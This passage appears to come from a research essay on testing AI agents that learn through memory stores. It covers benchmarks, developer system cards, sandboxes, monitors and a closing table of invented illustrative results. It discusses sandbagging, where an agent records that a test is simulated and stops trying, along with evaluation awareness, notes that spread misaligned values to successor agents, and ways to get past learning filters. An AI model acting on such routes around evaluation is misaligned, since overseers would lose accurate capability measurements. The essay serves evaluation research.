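Saving the original to disk creates a search problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey and proposed framework, describes "functional forgetting", in which a record still exists but ranks so low in the search results that the agent never reads it. Duplicates and outdated entries make this more likely as the store grows. The survey's curves of performance against store size are synthetic illustrations, so an evaluator cannot use them to decide how large a margin to add.

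### Faster work or greater ability

An agent can improve on a benchmark by reusing old solutions, which makes it hard to tell whether it has learned a skill. Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out such reuse in *EngramBench* with software projects that need the same skills but share no code or business rules. On a file-storage project, for example, an agent can learn how to recover from a crash halfway through saving a file. A later carbon-accounting project poses a similar problem in a different program.

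Tan and colleagues had a language model extract skills from the records of 30 learning projects and condense them into a library of 20. They then froze the library and gave it to GPT-5.5 for new projects that each took hours. They tested each library on four of the benchmark's 13 new projects, with three runs per project. To see which skills mattered, they also tested a library made from a history with about 70% of its text removed, and another with the core engineering skills removed.

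| Skill library | Hidden tests passed | Average coding time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 189 minutes |
| All 20 skills | 51.3% | 84 minutes |
| 20 skills from the reduced history | 52.6% | 92 minutes |
| 3 basic skills | 48.4% | At least 191 minutes |

The full library cut the agent's coding time by 55% but raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 4.6 percentage points. That gain was uneven, as one project improved by 14.8 points and another got slightly worse. The library made from the reduced history did best of all, which suggests that differences of a few points may be chance. Tan and colleagues conclude that skills guide the agent towards a sound design, while writing the exact code still depends on the model.

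This is some of the better evidence that an agent can carry general procedures to new work, and the gain in success is small enough for an ordinary safety margin to cover. But the evidence comes from one model, four projects and a library that could not grow during the test. A faster agent can also succeed more often when time is short. In the code-repair experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, for instance, the agent without memory often ran out of turns.

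### Long sequences of professional work

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on a much longer sequence. It contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task is a ladder of five connected assignments. In one, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. It works through all 120 ladders in order with its weights frozen, and it may keep memories and skills throughout.

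The exam compared 17 combinations of model and agent software. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels without a retry and 47.7% when it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. With the retry, it finished 23.3% of the ladders. The median gain from the retry was 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2.

These scores show that current agents still struggle with long professional projects, but they don't show how much memory helped. Some of the gain could come from the retry alone or from feedback the agent used immediately and never stored. The CLE Team notes that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require a matched comparison with a stateless baseline. An agent could also learn a good deal without passing more levels, because a level has about 27 requirements on average and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

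The exam does show how much the software around a model matters. With the same six models and a retry allowed, the agent programs Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw passed an average of 28.2% and 16.8% of levels, respectively. The programs differ in more than memory, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of memory either.

### Can notes carry a whole new field?

Better software could prevent many of these failures, for example by keeping raw records and retrieving them more reliably. It is less clear whether fixed weights also impose a limit that no memory system could overcome. Steven Byrnes argues that they do, in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026).

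Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asks hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. A typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another, so a newcomer can't understand it. A human student would study for weeks, and her brain would change until she could read the same sentence easily. The model's weights never change, so it processes the textbooks with the same weights for every token it produces, without any such learning.

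Byrnes argues that the model's own notes would not solve the problem because they are just more text about concepts it does not understand. If a student could send her finished notes back to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a model with $L$ layers can take about $L$ sequential reasoning steps before it has to produce a token. Byrnes thinks that understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more steps than that, because it depends on understanding matrices and matrix multiplication first.

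A critic replied that written text removes this limit. A model that writes $T$ tokens can take up to about $L \times T$ sequential steps, as long as the text carries the intermediate results forward. It might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it processes text, and build on that explanation later. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could make eigenvectors clear within a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. They disagree about whether a written explanation can replace a learned concept, and Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

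HunterJay makes the practical case for notes in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). On this view, an agent needs a long context window, a short list of memories that it always reads, and detailed documentation that it can look up. Suppose a model has a window of 1 million tokens and reserves 500,000 for the task at hand. If it completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the remaining space lasts

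$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

At 1,000 tokens a day, the memory space would last 500 days. HunterJay considers 1,000 tokens per task very high, since most memories could point to a document. By the time the space fills, the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the memories and condense them.

HunterJay accepts that agents don't use memory well yet. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy would respond to the note. HunterJay proposes a way to train this skill directly, but had not tested it. Developers would have a model write notes after a task, then reward it for how well fresh copies perform on new tasks with those notes. Some of the new tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them.

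HunterJay says that notes give a model information, but that real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. Byrnes would probably agree with much of that. The two differ mainly on how much valuable work needs new concepts. The critic in Byrnes's discussion said that AI research may need few of them, because models already know the relevant fields from training.

### What the 2026 results say about the dispute

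None of these experiments taught a model a whole new field, so they test Byrnes's claim only indirectly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent kept both raw puzzles and written lessons. The raw puzzles accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the lessons on their own never beat having no memory. This could be because written notes carry little understanding, or because models are bad at writing notes, as HunterJay thinks.

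Gou and colleagues' work on Experience Distillation supports HunterJay's view for ordinary jobs, since their agents improved greatly when given past attempts in context, before any weights changed. But the agents were repeating the same tasks, in a field the model already knew. In *EngramBench*, the skills saved a great deal of time but did little to improve the final result, which fits HunterJay's distinction between information and intelligence.

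Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models were not producing useful new conceptual frameworks. Models have become much stronger at research mathematics since then, so this impression is weaker evidence than it was. But that progress doesn't prove models can produce such frameworks, because a model can prove a new theorem using concepts it learned in training.

The findings on rewriting are a problem for HunterJay's plan, in which each new model condenses the memories it inherits. The damage might be limited, because models would rewrite the memories every 50 days rather than after every task, and the agent would still have its full documentation. Zhang and colleagues found that larger, less frequent updates helped. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it consolidated after each puzzle and 59.0% when it consolidated 32 at a time, but it scored 76.6% with the raw solutions.

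Even a limit of the kind Byrnes describes may be too high to help the fine-tuning bound much. Breaking into a company's network usually takes familiar techniques and detailed knowledge of one target, not a new branch of computer science, and notes can supply that knowledge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls an agent's updates bounded if the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the model that evaluators tested, and expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough for text-based learning of this kind. That optimism is about how an agent behaves, and a bounded change can still produce a large gain on a particular task, as when WebShop success rose from 20% to 64%.

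HunterJay's plan also changes when the gain arrives. If a new model with weights $\theta_2$ inherits a memory $m$ from its predecessor, it performs at $S(\theta_2, m)$ on its first day. Evaluators who fine-tuned the model and tested it with an empty memory would have measured $S(\theta_2^{*}, \varnothing)$, even though the memory already existed and they could have tested the model with it.

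## How to test an agent that will keep learning through memory

An agent that starts with an empty memory is harder to test than one that inherits existing notes, because its notes will come from work it has not done yet. Developers' publications from the autumn of 2026 often leave unclear whether, or how, their dangerous-capability tests dealt with memory.

### What developers tested in autumn 2026

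On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, handle recurring work, and follow up by email, text message and Slack. They run on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the risk levels for dots on the company's tests of the underlying model, which it treats as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. The appendix reports no new dangerous-capability test for dots, and it does not say whether the agent in the original tests had a memory store or, if so, what the store contained.

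This hardly affects the classification in cybersecurity, because Critical is already the top level. Biology has a level above High, so a gain from memory could still change the classification there.

OpenAI tested how persistence affects what dots tend to do. It gave GPT-6 Astra a clock, a way to wait, and simulated time budgets from four minutes to a year, then checked whether it broke rules or deceived users. The budget made little difference. But the model can let simulated time pass by waiting, so a simulated year doesn't amount to a year of experience. OpenAI also notes that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in this setting.

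Another test gave dots a short history. Each run had an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, all in one persistent environment, and the limits on what the agent was allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. Moderate violations of those limits appeared in 8.6% of runs with five related tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven total tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest of the increase could come from the accumulated history or from chance. This test measured a propensity, but evaluators could also measure a dangerous capability by repeating the test as the history grows.

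Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests are closer to the fine-tuning question. In the exercises with human users for Claude Mythos 5.1, most participants worked with a helpful-only version that had extended thinking, web search and research tools (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anthropic does not list a memory store among these aids. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the next model's card, which describes exercises in which people had 16 hours to complete a scenario. That is long for a test, but much shorter than the months over which a deployed agent could collect notes.

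Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, partly because it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. But the model readily revised an over-optimistic plan when a knowledgeable user challenged it. An agent with a memory store could save such corrections and use them later with a novice, so memory might reduce this weakness. Evaluators could test this by giving the model the experts' saved corrections in a new exercise with non-experts. Anthropic does not describe such a step in its account of the exercises.

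The developers' frameworks allow such tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its critical capability levels for "frontier AI models or systems", a phrase broad enough to include an agent together with its memory. Anthropic periodically reassesses all its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers them as of 15 July, and a recurring report like this could include results from agents that had been running for months.

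OpenAI has published both parts of a stronger test, but in separate studies. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks in one and gave dots a growing history in the other. Neither study gave a filled memory store to a model fine-tuned for dangerous tasks.

### Giving the fine-tuned copy a memory

The simplest improvement is to switch memory on for the fine-tuned copy. Evaluators would let the copy work through practice tasks, keep its notes, and then retake the test it took with an empty memory. This measures $S(\theta^{*}, m)$ directly, whereas the usual test relies on the assumption that it is no higher than $S(\theta^{*}, \varnothing)$. It would detect gains like the 14.6 points that transcripts added to a trained model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study. The extra work could be modest, because the evaluators have already done the fine-tuning.

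Fine-tuning a closed model for a dangerous task may produce a higher score than any user could reach, since users often cannot do this fine-tuning themselves. A low score would then be especially reassuring. For an open-weight model, which users can fine-tune, the test is closer to a realistic worst case.

The score can still be too low if fine-tuning has made the copy worse at using its context, so evaluators also need to score the original model with the same notes. They should also let the fine-tuned copy write its own notes, in case it uses those better.

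### Filling a store with invented experience

Evaluators who can't wait six months for an agent to fill its memory could have a language model invent logs of past jobs, lessons from them, and a library of skills. They can make this memory as large as they want. They could also create a worst case by having security experts write the most useful attack procedures they know.

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that a synthetic memory store can be as large as a real one but lack its history. In a real store, an early note affects what the agent does next, which affects what it writes down, and so on for months, with only some notes surviving. Evaluators who write all the entries at once can't reproduce those cumulative selection pressures. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a LessWrong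 series on continual learning, takes up Mallen's argument and adds that even if synthetic stores are good enough, they will make audits more expensive.

Mallen is mainly worried about values. For example, an agent might occasionally want to influence its successors and leave notes that make them want the same thing. Such notes could spread because of their content, and it is hard to predict which ones would.

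The objection has less force for a capability ceiling, because evaluators only need a store that helps the agent at least as much as any real store would, even if it isn't realistic. A manual by good security experts might well help the agent more than its own notes, particularly as agents often damage their notes by rewriting them. But the objection still applies to methods that the agent discovers and the experts don't know. For example, a fault-finding routine that an agent has corrected after forty real failures may contain steps that nobody would have thought of.

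Evaluators could reduce the problem by starting from real records. OpenAI did this when it tested the automatic reviewer that checks some of dots' actions. It took records of work by its employees' dots, removed identifying details, and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that an action became forbidden. Evaluators could edit real memory stores in a similar way, keeping months of history and changing only a few entries. They would first need agents that had been running for months, which a developer could get by using a new agent internally before release.

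### Letting the agent learn in a sandbox

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators let agents build up real experience in a controlled environment, which they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Many copies of the agent work there in parallel over many sessions. The evaluators can choose the tasks, simulate users who react to what the agent does, or let the agent decide what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the agent's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test the agent's capabilities and propensities. This gives a curve over time for each copy, instead of the single score from an ordinary evaluation.

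They want these curves to show, among other things, whether an agent's capabilities can grow indefinitely and, if not, how high they can go. The fine-tuning bound is meant to answer the same question without running the agent.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would also use the sandbox records to train predictive monitors. A monitor would forecast an agent's later test results from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. Developers could use it after the agent's release to flag when the agent seems likely to develop a dangerous capability. Each forecast would need an uncertainty estimate, because some histories may be much harder to predict than others.

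They describe two obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences between agents grow until their futures have little in common. If a difference starts at $d_0$ and grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$ per task, then after $n$ tasks it is about

$$d_n \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda n}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, for example, the difference grows tenfold every 46 tasks. A monitor that measured the starting state ten times more precisely could therefore forecast only 46 tasks further ahead. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for an agent with notes, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

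The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. The agent's stored notes influence which notes it retrieves and writes next, so a habit can reinforce itself. Even if every copy in the sandbox settles into harmless habits, a copy with an unusual history could settle into different ones.

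For a capability ceiling, chaos is probably the smaller problem, because evaluators only need to estimate how capable the best agent could be, not predict which agent will become dangerous. Rare histories are harder to deal with. Suppose 1 in 100 histories would give the agent a dangerous skill. Fifty sandbox runs would miss all of them with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, and it would take about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. If a million people used the product, about 10,000 of their agents would acquire the skill. Someone who wanted the skill could also give an agent the right experiences on purpose.

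Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to design general-purpose systems without these obstacles, but say that only experiments can show this. They also consider the view that language-model agents are already impossible to test fully, because users can build new software around any model. They see this view as compatible with their own position, but it still limits sandbox results, because a curve for one memory system does not cover a better one that a user builds later.

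They expect existing output filters to keep catching clearly harmful outputs, but to miss some newly learned abilities or notice them too late, so they don't share the view that these filters are enough. They also don't think evaluators can rerun every test after each step of learning, as is usual for systems that learn a fixed list of tasks. A general-purpose agent can do too many things for this, and it learns something different from each user.

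A sandbox also has to seem real enough for the agent to do its best work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures that suggest this is getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, according to an automated review of the model's internal activity, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

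Memory could make sandbagging worse. If an agent works out in its third session that its users are simulated, it can write this down and know it in every later session. A flat curve might then mean that the agent had stopped trying, which is a good reason to keep fine-tuning in the test as a defence.

### Testing agents after release

Evaluators can avoid simulated histories by testing agents that real people are using. This fits Redwood Research's suggestion to treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary periods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of a learning system expire, and suggests that evaluators state how long a result should remain valid. It also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned, and re-testing the system automatically once it differs too much from the version that was tested.

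These proposals are mainly about changing weights, and it is hard to interpret how far weights have moved from the tested state. For a text store, a developer could reasonably start with simple triggers, such as re-testing after a certain number of new notes or when the agent gets new tools. The developer should also re-test when someone loads another agent's store, because the agent gains from the copied notes immediately and a fixed monthly schedule could miss the change for weeks.

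A learning agent may also learn from the test itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continuous evaluation could teach a system to pass tests without making it any safer. If the agent's memory is a text store, evaluators can easily avoid this by copying the store, testing an agent that uses the copy, and then deleting the copy. The deployed agent will have no record of the test.

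Re-testing is expensive, and Mallen points out that by then the auditing team may be busy with the next model. Developers could test just a sample of agents, but that would again miss rare histories. They would also need permission to use customers' notes, which may contain passwords and business secrets. And a test in the third month can't undo what an agent did in the second. So re-testing is better for checking an existing ceiling than for setting one.

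### Adding a margin

A developer can also keep its usual test and add a margin for what memory might contribute, which takes almost no extra work. But the margin is hard to choose, because the gains in published experiments range from 4.6 points in *EngramBench* to 44 on WebShop. If a fine-tuned copy scores 55%, adding 44 points gives a ceiling of 99%, which is too close to 100% to be of much use.

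It would be better to measure the gain on harmless work that resembles the dangerous task, such as finding faults in a computer network, and carry it over. Even then, evaluators have to choose what to carry over. Suppose memory closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on the harmless work. If it does the same for the copy at 55%, the ceiling is

$$55 + 0.25 \times (100 - 55) \approx 66\%.$$

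For a copy that scores 0%, the same rule gives a ceiling of 25%. If the evaluators had assumed that memory multiplies the score by some factor, the ceiling would be 0%. They may not be able to tell from the harmless work which rule is right, and the choice matters most for the hardest tasks, where current models score close to zero.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by assuming that a model has already crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, although it could not be fully confident that this was true. It made the same assumption for Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, extra capability from memory doesn't change the decision until the model reaches the next threshold. However, stronger safeguards also block some harmless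 requests from legitimate users.

### Limiting, inspecting and resetting the store

Developers can also make the fine-tuning bound easier to satisfy by restricting what an agent can remember, because the bound then has to cover fewer possible memories. They could cap the size of the store, delete old notes (as GitHub does with Copilot's), or block users from importing other agents' skills. Mallen also suggests giving agents several independent stores, running some agents without memory, and resetting them from time to time. A reset returns the agent to the empty memory that evaluators tested, but also erases everything useful it had learned.

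Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two related controls. Gated adaptation stops an agent from accumulating experience past the point where evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour. A circuit breaker pauses or rolls back learning when a monitor detects that the agent is becoming unpredictable.

An agent's memory store is much easier to inspect if it is readable text. This is partly why *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic about audits, despite Mallen's objection. Overseers can read what has changed, filter what the agent chose to keep, and remove memories if the agent has drifted too far from the version they tested. The post treats readability and boundedness as matters of degree, so a text store with 100,000 entries is readable in principle but may be hard to oversee in practice.

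Dangerous skills are also harder to spot in an agent's notes than bad intentions. For example, "Check which services share an account" is useful advice for both a system administrator and an attacker. A reviewer could concentrate on the entries that agents load most often, which resembles Mallen's suggestion to track how often a memory is referenced. The reviewer could then test an agent with and without each of those entries.

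Limits on the official memory store may not cover memories kept elsewhere. Mallen notes that a shared code base or a Slack workspace can act as long-term memory. If an agent has written its lessons into code comments, clearing its note files won't remove them. A user can also save a copy of a good memory store before a reset and reload it afterwards. None of the developer's limits apply to someone who runs an open-weight model with their own memory software.

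### Knowledge that filtering removed

Some developers try to make a model safer by removing dangerous material, such as papers on enhancing viruses, from its original training data. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, this is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model for harm. But an agent that learns after release can find the missing material and keep it. Current models can read it too, but they can absorb only a limited amount in one context, while an agent with memory could study it over many sessions.

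The post suggests filtering what the agent learns after release, but notes that an attacker could evade the filter by presenting the material one piece at a time. A company that lets users fine-tune its model can inspect the whole dataset before training starts. A filter that receives one harmless-looking page on Monday and another on Thursday has much less information to work with. If the agent stores its memory as text, the filter can at least check everything kept so far for dangerous combinations.

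Filtering training data can make the fine-tuning bound too low. If filtering makes a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning, the fine-tuned copy may score low because the training failed to restore the removed knowledge, which the deployed agent could still read from its notes. This is easier to test than most kinds of future experience because the developer knows what it removed. Evaluators can put the removed documents, or good summaries of them, into a memory store and test the filtered model with it. If the score rises sharply, filtering protects only those deployments in which the agent can't obtain the documents.

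### A test plan with illustrative numbers

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent with note files and a skill library, and worries that people could use it to break into company networks. The developer's evaluators build several hundred practice networks, fine-tune a copy of the model on some of them, and keep 400 for testing. The score is the share of test networks the agent breaks into.

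The evaluators then run five copies of the original agent in a sandbox. Each copy does 1,000 system maintenance and authorised security tasks and gets the kind of feedback real users would give. None of the tasks involves a test network. The evaluators save a copy of each agent's memory store after 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks, then test each saved store with both the original model and the fine-tuned copy.

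At each stage, the evaluators use 200 of the test networks to choose the best of the five stores, then report its score on the other 200 so that luck doesn't inflate the result. The plan needs 5,000 runs for learning, 6,000 to choose the stores and 1,600 for the final scores. At 20 minutes a task, each history takes about two weeks. More computers would allow more histories but would not shorten any of them, since each task has to follow the one before.

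The table shows four invented sets of results. All four have the same stateless baseline and the same fine-tuned score, so a test without memory could not distinguish them.

| What the evaluators test | Bound holds | Notes overtake training | Training and notes add up | Fine-tuned copy uses notes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no memory (stateless baseline) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
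| Fine-tuned copy, no memory | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Original model, notes from 10 tasks | 24% | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Original model, notes from 100 tasks | 32% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Original model, notes from 1,000 tasks | 34% | 68% | 34% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned copy, notes from 10 tasks | 55% | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned copy, notes from 100 tasks | 56% | 71% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned copy, notes from 1,000 tasks | 55% | 80% | 73% | 50% |

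In the "bound holds" column, notes help the original model, but the gain levels off far below 55%, and the notes add nothing to the fine-tuned copy. This pattern supports the bound for agents that use this memory system for this kind of work.

When notes overtake training, the original model reaches 68% after 1,000 tasks, 13 points above the supposed ceiling. With 200 test networks, the standard error of this difference is about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators who stopped after 100 tasks would have seen 48% and wrongly concluded that the bound held.

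When the gains from training and notes add up, whether the 55% ceiling holds depends on who can fine-tune the model. The original model never gets above 34%, so 55% is a good ceiling for a closed model that users can't train for break-ins. It fails for an open-weight model, because somebody could combine training and notes to reach 73%. Adding a margin of 15 points would raise the ceiling to 70%, which covers the 68% in the previous case but not the 73% here.

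In the last column, fine-tuning has damaged the copy's ability to use its context, and adding notes lowers its score. Evaluators who tested only the copy, with and without memory, would think the notes were useless, even though the original model reaches 68% with the same notes.

A further test could show what kind of learning let the agent exceed the bound. Evaluators would test the agent and the fine-tuned copy on networks the agent had maintained in the sandbox. They would test the copy both with and without a sheet of the local facts the agent had learned, such as account names and which servers trust each other. Suppose the agent scores 80% and the copy scores 55% without the sheet. If the sheet raises the copy to 82%, knowledge of the networks explains the gap, and evaluators can account for it by supplying such facts in their tests. If the copy reaches only 60% with the sheet, the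 agent's notes probably contain methods that the fine-tuning did not teach.

Real results may be less clear than any of these. Suppose the original model scored 24%, 38% and 52% after 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. It would still be below 55%, but would have gained 14 points with each tenfold increase in tasks. If that continued, it would reach 66% after 10,000 tasks. The evaluators could run the sandbox longer, although 10,000 tasks would take about 20 weeks at the same speed. Otherwise, the developer could release the agent with a memory store that stops growing after 1,000 tasks, and raise the limit as longer tests finish.
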